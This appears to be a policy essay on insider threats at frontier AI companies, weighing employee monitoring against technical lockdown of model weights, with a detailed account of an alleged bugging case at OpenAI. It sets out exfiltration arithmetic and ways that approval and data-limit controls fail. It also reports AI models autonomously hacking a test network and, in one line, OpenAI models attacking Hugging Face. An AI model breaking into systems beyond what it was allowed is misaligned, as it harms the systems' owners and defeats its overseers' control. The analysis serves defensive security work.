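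Claims about espionage can also grow as people repeat them. A caption in Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* (2026) described the OpenAI discovery as perhaps the "first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm", within days of the arrest and before any trial. But a jury had convicted the Google engineer nine months earlier. Gladstone AI wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that foreign powers had probably penetrated the leading labs. Mahmood later told Congress, citing that report, that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. A reader who sees both statements could easily count one source twice.

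A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The companies also have an interest in avoiding strict security, because it slows them down. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which a company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone loses ground to its competitors, even if the country would be better off if they all accepted it. Some of the warnings have come from employees with no security product to sell. OpenAI staff had pressed for better security for years, and AsiaOne reports that some former employees were not surprised when the company found the recorder.

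How much slowdown is worth accepting depends on how much would otherwise leak. Aschenbrenner rightly says that keeping a national lead while progressing at 90% of full speed is better than having no lead because rivals steal everything at once, but few people would dispute that. Suppose instead that rivals get only a share of new insights, and that the lead consists of the insights they don't get. Security that slows progress by 10% and stops every leak is then worthwhile if more than 10% of insights would have leaked. If half would have leaked, security that causes the same slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts the share below about 44%. Those requirements are modest enough to favour Aschenbrenner's view, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share that leaks now. Close monitoring would also have to stop enough of the leaks that remain after less disruptive limits on access to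 justify the slowdown it adds.

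## The case against close monitoring

Most critics of close monitoring agree that foreign governments want American AI. John C. Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, told a House committee that Chinese economic espionage is a real challenge and that Congress has a responsibility to address it (Yang, 2026, *Testimony of John C. Yang*). But he objected to investigators who treat ancestry as evidence, and advised the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (quoted in Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

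Few of these critics have written about monitoring AI researchers. Whistleblower advocates mostly developed their arguments against federal agencies, and Asian American scientists developed theirs against prosecutors. Meta employees objected to a program that recorded their screens to train AI, not to catch spies. Some of these arguments apply well to a company guarding model weights, and others apply only in part.

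### How much theft there is to stop

The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 is weak evidence that insiders are taking models. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. By mid-October they had not charged anyone with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether the engineer was working for a foreign state, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, but Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, described it as a $14 development board. Both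 descriptions may be fair, since cheap hardware can run good encryption, but a $14 part isn't evidence of a state with a large budget.

In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang considered allegations that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. They argued that an attempted operation does not show that anyone stole technology, and that overreacting can weaken the industry policymakers want to protect. They were not writing about AI company staff, however, and they also warned against doing too little.

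Advocates of monitoring can reply that a competent spy leaves no public trace. RAND's experts said much the same about state attacks in general. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The reply is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it, and advocates could make it even if insider theft were rare. A reviewer with access to the classified cases could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many insiders have taken weights or insights from AI companies, and how many of those thefts would have been exposed by access logs alone.

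Some copying also involves no employee. One example is distillation, which comes first on Mahmood's list of Chinese methods. In 2023 an outside hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. Watching staff does not stop distillation, and it might not have stopped the hacker.

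But neither of these methods gave anyone the weights, which an insider might be able to take. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also detect a hacker who has taken over an employee's account. This objection therefore lowers the value of monitoring without removing it. How much depends on what a rival would gain from an insider theft beyond what it can already copy from outside.

### Innocent people and their records

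Under close monitoring, employees can attract suspicion for very little. According to Krouse, a reporter for The Information, when Google was looking for people leaking sensitive information, its security teams reportedly flagged employees who had looked up the cost of COBRA, which lets American workers keep their health insurance after leaving a job. Drafting a resignation letter could also attract attention. People who are about to leave may well be more likely to take files, but most of them steal nothing. Because thieves are rare, even a fairly accurate system will mostly flag innocent people.

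A flag does not have to lead to an accusation. If an analyst checks whether a departing engineer has copied unusual files, finds nothing and closes the case, the engineer is barely harmed. The harm is much greater if the flag stays on file or reaches the engineer's manager. To judge this argument, outsiders would need to know how many people a company clears and what happens to them afterwards. Whatever the answers, a company that already logs large-scale copying of sensitive files may not need to know which employees are pricing health insurance.

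Meta's employees pointed out that monitoring records are themselves a risk. In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens in certain work applications to teach AI agents how people use software. In May, flyers calling the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several offices, according to TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects the right to organise, and British staff began a union drive. One engineer called the screen capture "an invasion of my privacy" in a post that nearly 20,000 colleagues saw, according to Futurism.

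More than 1,600 employees signed the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*. They argued that the employee-tracking program would inevitably collect health information and Social Security numbers, which someone might then expose. *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes how Meta later exposed data from the program to other employees. Meta's chief technology officer admitted that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Meta paused the program, and a spokesperson said in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* that the company had no indication of improper access.

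The petitioners were right about the risk, which also applies to security monitoring. Recordings of researchers' screens at a frontier AI company would contain the algorithmic insights the company wants to protect, so a thief who gained access to the archive could collect insights from many researchers at once. Defenders of monitoring can answer that a security team could record less than Meta did and delete it sooner. That is a good answer for access logs, which contain few secrets, but a weaker one for screen recordings and private messages. Independent audits of how often companies lose control of such archives would show how large the risk is.

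### Suspicion by nationality

Yang's main example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter economic espionage for the Chinese government. Almost 90% of the defendants in the department's own press releases were of Asian descent. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because even a fair investigation of China's agents might charge many people of Chinese descent. It is more telling that only 19 of the 77 cases MIT Technology Review examined included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Yang also cites broader research on prosecutions under that act, which found that defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or receive only probation for a false statement. This suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence.

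Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, sent publicly available information to a former classmate in China and put him in touch with a colleague, who reported her. Investigators asked when she had last seen the classmate. She answered, "I think 2011", but it had been 2012. Prosecutors pursued her for making a false statement and then dropped all charges, but her employer still moved to fire her. In 2018 a federal review board ruled that she should be reinstated and suggested that officials had withheld evidence in her favour. An AI company could do similar damage to an employee's career without involving the police.

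These worries are current. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, as saying in June that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", although most investigations had not yet led to charges. A year earlier, the Stanford physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson had sent congressional leaders a letter against reviving the original programme. More than 1,000 university faculty and six Nobel laureates backed it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF, 2025). These researchers work mostly on open science at universities, which have far less to keep secret than a frontier AI company.

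Supporters of stricter rules say their concern is citizenship and coercion, not ancestry. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited China's National Intelligence Law when they asked the government to restrict Chinese nationals' access to US national laboratories, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). But a rule about Chinese citizens would not cover an American in debt or the Saudi engineer arrested at OpenAI.

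Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* has a better reply, which is to vet people according to their access, contacts and conduct. Most employees would need only basic checks, while the few who can move raw weights would face the strictest ones. One US arms-export rule already works partly like this. Under that rule, nationality alone does not bar an employee from controlled material, and employers can screen for "substantive contacts" such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing financial ties there. This is a clear improvement, but an engineer who visits parents in Shanghai every year and sends them money would have both kinds of contact, so the result depends on whether reviewers can distinguish family ties from ties to a spy network.

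A nationality rule can cut off more people than it covers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing two of its models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

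A company could test itself for bias by comparing employees with the same access. If it investigates Chinese-born engineers more often than their colleagues, and finds wrongdoing in a smaller share of those cases, it is probably investigating them on weaker grounds.

### Staff who stop reporting problems

Employees often see wrongdoing long before the public or the government does, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its case for protecting whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. One case concerned OpenAI's reported tool for finding leakers, which AIWI considers a system for deterring future disclosures.

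Civil-liberties groups have made this argument about the government for over a decade. In POGO's *22 Organizations Ask the IC IG to Investigate Insider Threat Program* (2016), groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, PEN American Center and the free-market R Street Institute complained that an intelligence official had grouped Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency whistleblower, with two mass killers in a training session. The official had also defined insider threats to include anyone who damages the reputation of a government body or business by exposing inside information. The order that created the government's insider threat programme prohibited its use against lawful whistleblowers but included no way to enforce the ban.

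The US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, later accepted part of the criticism. POGO's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* describes guidance in which the office warned that overly broad monitoring can discourage lawful disclosures, including those to Congress and the press. The office also recognised that agencies need to protect classified information.

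People at AI companies have similar fears, though not only about monitoring. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Employees with such fears may also stop reporting security problems. The public learned how broad access at OpenAI had been because five people spoke anonymously to Reuters. A search for leakers could have caught people who were complaining that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft.

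Defenders of monitoring can cite the 16 anonymous disclosures in a year, six of them about OpenAI, as evidence that people still speak up, but nobody can count the concerns that employees kept to themselves. A company could also watch access to its weights closely while giving staff a safe way to report problems. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, says in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that good internal channels reduce misconduct and reveal risks early, which is in the company's interest too.

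AIWI and Coventry University are surveying employees of frontier AI companies, which should show how people feel about raising concerns. Comparing the number of reports before and after a company introduces new monitoring would be more informative. Koch has asked companies to publish statistics on how employees use their internal channels and what happens to the reports, which would make that comparison possible.

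### Where company secrets and public safety part

AI companies and the public both want to keep the weights of a dangerous model, and the insights needed to build one, from hostile states. But companies keep many other secrets, and officials often treat them all alike. After the OpenAI arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that theft of intellectual property involving superintelligence technology seriously threatens national security. According to the Department of Justice, people in the bugged conference room discussed proprietary research but also commercial matters such as product plans. A competitor who learned OpenAI's next launch date might cost the company a great deal of money without making anyone less safe.

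The public can benefit from a leak that hurts the company. In April 2025, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. The disclosure embarrassed OpenAI and was useful to customers and lawmakers, but it would hardly help a foreign government build a model. The 2023 break-in is another example. OpenAI told its employees about this security failure but not the public, which had good reason to know.

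Some secrecy protects only a company's reputation. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Such an agreement does nothing to stop espionage, because an employee can criticise a company without revealing anything a spy would want.

A company's commercial interest in protecting its weights can also be weaker than the public's. Moonshot AI gives away Kimi K3's weights, so it has no commercial reason to keep them secret, whatever the public might prefer. A company that expects to replace a model within months may not want to pay for strong protection, even if the stolen model could do harm for years, because other people would bear much of that harm. Companies guided only by commercial interests may therefore underprotect their weights while doing more than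 they should to protect their reputations.

The two kinds of secret can be hard to separate. A memo that reveals a rushed safety test may also explain how to get dangerous answers out of the model, and Transformer accepts that executives rightly fear staff releasing trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". A model's commercial value also gives its owner a reason to guard it, which benefits the public, so a company's self-interest doesn't discredit its security programme.

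Before searching anyone's messages, a company could still ask whether the leaked information would help someone build, run or steal a dangerous model. If not, it would need a justification other than national security. The subjects of its past leak investigations would be good evidence of what the programme protects. The critics would be right that it mainly protects the company if, for example, 35 of 40 investigations in a year concerned embarrassing news stories, but their objection would be much weaker if most concerned weights and training methods.

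## The case for locking down the weights instead of watching people

A company has less reason to search an engineer's messages for signs of disloyalty if the engineer cannot copy the weights. Supporters of the third position would therefore restrict what anyone can do with the weights, so that security depends less on working out who might steal them. A good restriction hinders a spy, a blackmailed employee and a careless one. It applies to every engineer regardless of where they were born, and the company doesn't need to know about anyone's debts or family.

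RAND set out the most detailed version of these restrictions in 2024, alongside its security levels. The higher levels also include vetting and monitoring, which the restrictions aren't meant to replace. But at SL3, the lowest level meant to stop insiders, RAND stresses three measures against them: giving fewer people access to the weights, making copying difficult even for those people, and maintaining independent layers of defence so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. None of these requires the company to watch how its employees behave.

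### Using a model without being able to copy it

Most people who work on a model need to use it but don't need to read the file containing its weights. Someone testing its answers can send and receive text. A researcher training it further can send in data and get back the calculations needed to adjust it, through software that the security team has checked. This prevents a careless employee from leaving a copy on a laptop, and it stops most would-be thieves acting alone. The checks have to be thorough, because RAND warns that someone could extract the whole model by repeatedly using seemingly harmless software that reveals only one weight at a time.

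RAND suggests two ways to give researchers more freedom when their work needs it. They could run any code on a secure server that releases very little data, or read the weights freely in a closed room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. The room is secure only because people can't carry much away in their heads or on paper.

At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people use the restricted server, 50 use the closed room, and 20 make copies of the weights. The last number can't be zero, because a company sometimes has to copy a model to a new data centre. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. These limits leave a foreign recruiter with fewer useful targets and give the company less reason to suspect everyone else, though they don't show whether one of the 20 is disloyal.

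Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces make the choice easier, since many people can safely work with a model if few of them can copy it. But many existing research tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying what happens inside a model, need full access to the weights.

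### Two-person approval and encryption during use

An engineer who can't copy the weights may still be able to change the software that prevents copying. SL3 therefore requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours, which gives other colleagues time to notice and block a malicious change. The delay also helps if a hacker takes over two employees' computers overnight and uses one to approve changes made on the other. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone.

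Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine might be able to read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. In RAND's version, the decryption key never leaves that part, and the chip runs only code that the company has checked in advance, which can output the model's answers but not the weights. This would protect against the developer's own administrators and those at cloud companies, who were the main worry in the dispute over Anthropic's policy.

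RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a promising next step. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical tampering.

RAND also proposes a sealed device that would store the weights and could run or fine-tune the model, but could never output the weights. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already protect their most important keys in similar hardware. If the device worked, nobody at the company would need permission to read the weights, so the company would have much less reason to investigate its staff. RAND knew of no such device for AI, and many practical questions remained open, including how to keep the weights synchronised across many chips during training.

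### How long a theft takes when little data can leave

A company can also limit how much data leaves the place where it keeps the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. A connection that carries 100 megabits a second could move them in about 44 hours. If only 1 gigabyte can leave each day, the same theft would take about five and a half years. The thief would have to go unnoticed all that time, and the model would probably be obsolete by the end.

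A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that a compressed copy can still perform well and that part of a model might provide dangerous abilities. It advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. RAND's example limit for SL4 is also stricter than 1 gigabyte a day. It allows the data leaving in a year to total no more than 5% of the size of the weights. The table compares these limits.

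| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (2 terabytes) | A tenth of the file | A one-paragraph insight (1 kilobyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | Under a second |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 200 days | Under a second |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 2 years | Under a second |

Under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a patient thief could still take 200 gigabytes in 200 days. The limit doesn't stop anyone from stealing insights, since a million paragraphs would fit within one day's allowance. RAND also warns that data limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

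At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. An administrator can change a software setting from a desk, but would have to visit the data centre to replace a cable.

A limit on outgoing data also restricts how many answers a company can send its customers. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows 100 gigabytes. At about four bytes per token, that is 25 billion tokens a year, or roughly 800 a second, which might serve a few dozen people at once. A company could run many installations, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but an attacker who controlled ten of them could take data out ten times as fast.

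This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about data limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Data limits seem much better suited to a research cluster, where few people need large outputs, than to servers that answer millions of customers.

### What RAND would still require of staff

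Even with these protections, both RAND studies include measures aimed at staff. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The table shows the main additions from SL3 up.

| Level | To protect weights (RAND) | To protect insights (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems | Screening for new staff in relevant roles; software that flags unusual behaviour; random checks of desks and devices |
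| 4 | An insider-threat programme for everyone on the internal network; a stricter one, with some monitoring, for people with direct access to the weights; occasional integrity tests | Surveillance of movements and messages; prior approval for foreign travel; disclosure of relationships; compulsory holidays; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Supervision of everyone who works with the system; physical protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Government clearance or an equivalent check; no remote work; confinement to one compartment for the most sensitive work; possibly housing on site |

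The measures for insiders are more intrusive from level 4 upwards. At SL4, a company can protect the weights with restricted cables and guarded servers, so it needs to know less about its employees' lives. At ISL4, it has fewer such options. Some staff measures involve little surveillance, however. Compulsory holidays help because whoever takes over the absent person's work may notice anything irregular.

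Strong technical security is expensive too. At SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4, it recommends a team of about 100 that can overrule product managers and senior leaders. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements for storing weights at SL4. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much outside code. The company would then have to secure that software or write its own.

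RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that some of the work would take years. At that level, a company must follow its security rules even when breaking them would be the quickest way to restore service after an outage.

The experts in the 2024 study largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. They disagreed most about measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND's levels are therefore a better guide to what a company could do than to how much safer each step would make it.

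Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights would cause little disruption at ISL1 and ISL2 and noticeable constraints at ISL3. They think ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how a company operates altogether. Their experts disagreed about physical protections such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Most experts from the intelligence community thought these were essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need or the cost. People with intelligence experience may know of attacks that others have never seen, but they are also used to workplaces where security takes priority over speed.

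### When administrators work together

Two-person approval fails if both people are compromised. Suppose 20 people can copy the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the rate Dean assumed for staff with privileged access. If the chances are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 20 is compromised, but less than a 0.5% chance that at least two are. Requiring two people would cut the risk by a factor of about 20.

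In practice the benefit is probably smaller, because the chances are not independent. A state that recruits one administrator can ask which colleagues are in debt, or have the administrator recommend a second recruit for a job. An honest colleague may also approve a friend's request without reading it closely. RAND therefore recommends that, at SL4, even two people together need further approval to physically reach the servers, and that hardware prevent anyone from altering the logs.

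Data limits for each researcher can also fail if several accounts are used together. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, up to 50 accounts may each take 1 gigabyte a month from the secure server. One researcher would need almost 17 years to remove a tenth of a 2-terabyte file, but 50 could do it in four months. A plot by 50 researchers is hard to imagine, but one hacker might take over 50 accounts. A strict limit on the total taken by all accounts, which RAND also suggests, would deal with both.

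None of this helps much if the company's leaders decide to hand over the weights, which RAND lists as a possible attack. For SL4, RAND recommends telling all employees how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. So even a company with secure weights may need its staff to feel free to speak up.

A company that locks down its weights still has to trust people, but mainly those who manage the security controls, so it can largely confine its strictest vetting and logging to them.

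### Insights and compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. A company can still block screenshots and personal devices, as they recommend at ISL3. At ISL4, the operating system marks sensitive files and anything copied from them, then blocks saving them to unapproved locations. These controls should prevent many accidental leaks and hinder a thief who needs the documents, but not one who remembers the method.

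Compartmentalisation limits how much each person knows. At ISL2, it is a habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, the company lists who may enter each compartment, and software enforces the lists. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments also have separate staff and suppliers. For example, a company might separate the people who design a model's architecture from those who prepare its training data. A spy on either team could still leak that team's work, but not everything a rival would need to reproduce the model.

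Compartmentalization can hurt research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this makes keeping people within one compartment particularly hard in AI. A company's own AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant with access to all of the company's code may reveal one team's methods to an engineer on another, without anyone intending it.

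Compartments also need some monitoring. At ISL3, software records when information passes between them and raises an alert if, say, someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. These records cover documents, so they are less intrusive than a search of private messages, but also less useful against someone who simply talks to a competitor.

### Outside attackers using AI

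Restricting access to the weights won't help if an attacker can break through the restrictions, and AI is making break-ins easier. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reported its tests of three OpenAI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network's design had passed a security review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls it the hardest such network the institute has built.

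GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI's Most Challenging* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older 32-step simulation run by the AI Security Institute, but succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

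The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into an AI company.

Real targets also seem to be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". Even so, OpenAI said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability. A model can reach that threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

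Safeguards on OpenAI's servers also don't restrain someone using a different model. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, and it later measured smaller gaps. The institute cautioned that downloadable models might not match the most recent advances, but if they do, attackers could have similar abilities within a year or so, without any safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organisations to reassess their resilience.

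These results weaken the case for concentrating on employees, because such an attack may not need an insider. They also weaken confidence in many technical controls, because access lists, approval systems and restricted interfaces are all software, and these models are increasingly good at finding flaws in it. Physical restrictions should hold up better. For SL4, RAND already recommends not relying on software alone at the most critical points, because it expects states to have many undisclosed ways to break in.

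The data limits also help here. An attacker who breaks in after five hours and then copies 2 terabytes at 100 megabits a second could finish in just over two days. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day wouldn't slow the break-in, but it would give the company months or years to discover it, provided someone was looking. Zero Energy had no defenders, so the test gives little evidence of how soon a good security team would have noticed the attack. That team would mainly need to watch machines and network traffic, not employees' conversations.

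Some of the same protections can help contain AI models that misbehave. After its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. This is one case, and the changes may fall well short of SL4, but it shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay to secure its systems.

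## What insiders have taken or tried to take

In the best-known cases, people with inside access have taken, or are accused of taking, chip designs, source code, users' personal data and recordings of meetings. None of these cases involves an employee taking the weights of a closed frontier model. A few models have leaked, but none was a leading company's closely guarded top model. Only some of these cases have reached a verdict, and the most recent, at OpenAI, is awaiting trial.

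### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, which they used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials and business partners, according to an FBI agent's affidavit described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

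It isn't clear why anyone looked behind the television. Cross (2026), in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*, says a team that searches for listening devices found the recorder during a routine sweep. That is plausible, but the article appeared on a minor website, and the Department of Justice says only that OpenAI personnel discovered the recorder and worked out that someone had installed it around September 28.

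On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi citizen who had lived legally in the United States since 2020. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he worked on a product team. Prosecutors charged him with one violation of the Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

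Most of the evidence in the affidavit comes from cameras and logs. About six weeks before the recorder was built, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent OpenAI provides to staff which meeting rooms held at least six people and where outside partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to get help building a recorder. Prosecutors have not charged her. Cameras showed Alfozan near the conference room on ten days that month, but the room itself had no camera when the recorder was installed.

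By October 5 there was a camera, and it filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second circuit board of the same kind. He later sent the company a list of things missing from the bag, which included cash, headphones and sunglasses but no circuit board. Two local news reports, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* and Focal News's *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), described the October 5 footage as showing him planting the device, but OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier, so the footage can't show him planting it.

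OpenAI says it asked its own AI models to work out what the device was, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*. Cross claims that the models found the recorder and identified Alfozan, although the same article credits the search team with finding it. OpenAI's more modest account is better supported. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt the files on the memory card, so its analysis produced no recordings.

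So in October, nobody outside the investigation knew whether the recorder had captured anything. Prosecutors have since reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. They say dozens are recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many include discussion of possible trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's reporting. At least one recording allegedly includes representatives of a foreign government. Focal News adds that investigators found AI-generated transcripts, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

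If OpenAI is right that someone installed the recorder on September 28, any recordings from earlier in the month must have come from other equipment or an earlier visit. The alleged recording would then have gone on for weeks before anyone noticed.

#### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. In May 2026 this person told him on WhatsApp that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he allegedly replied "100", apparently in agreement. Prosecutors also describe messages to representatives of the Saudi communications ministry. According to Bot Mutiny, Alfozan was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm that also lists a prince as a partner. CNBC reported no accusation against the prince.

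Alfozan, his wife and their infant son had one-way tickets to Riyadh for October 12, three days after his arrest, and his wife and son left without him. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets for the wife and son. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

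Some of this could have an innocent explanation. A government trying to build an AI industry would want to recruit a Saudi engineer at OpenAI whether or not he was spying, and Saudi Arabia has paid bail for other citizens charged in the United States. In an October filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They called the conduct criminal either way.

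#### Detention, bond and the attempt to revoke it

Alfozan's lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the one-way ticket was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse nevertheless ordered him held, finding a significant risk that he would not return to court. Tse compared the consulate's offer to "a blank check".

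Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's coverage. The defence then asked again for his release, arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. On November 24 Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

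Alfozan was to put up $500,000 and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Prosecutors asked the court on November 25 to revoke his release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to flee as before, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3. His lawyer replied that Alfozan was complying with every condition and would not flee. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

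The two sides' statements about trade secrets can be reconciled. Someone can record a conversation that includes a trade secret without committing trade-secret theft, which also requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Prosecutors say they have the recordings. They have not charged him with theft of trade secrets, economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent, though they warned in October that more charges might follow.

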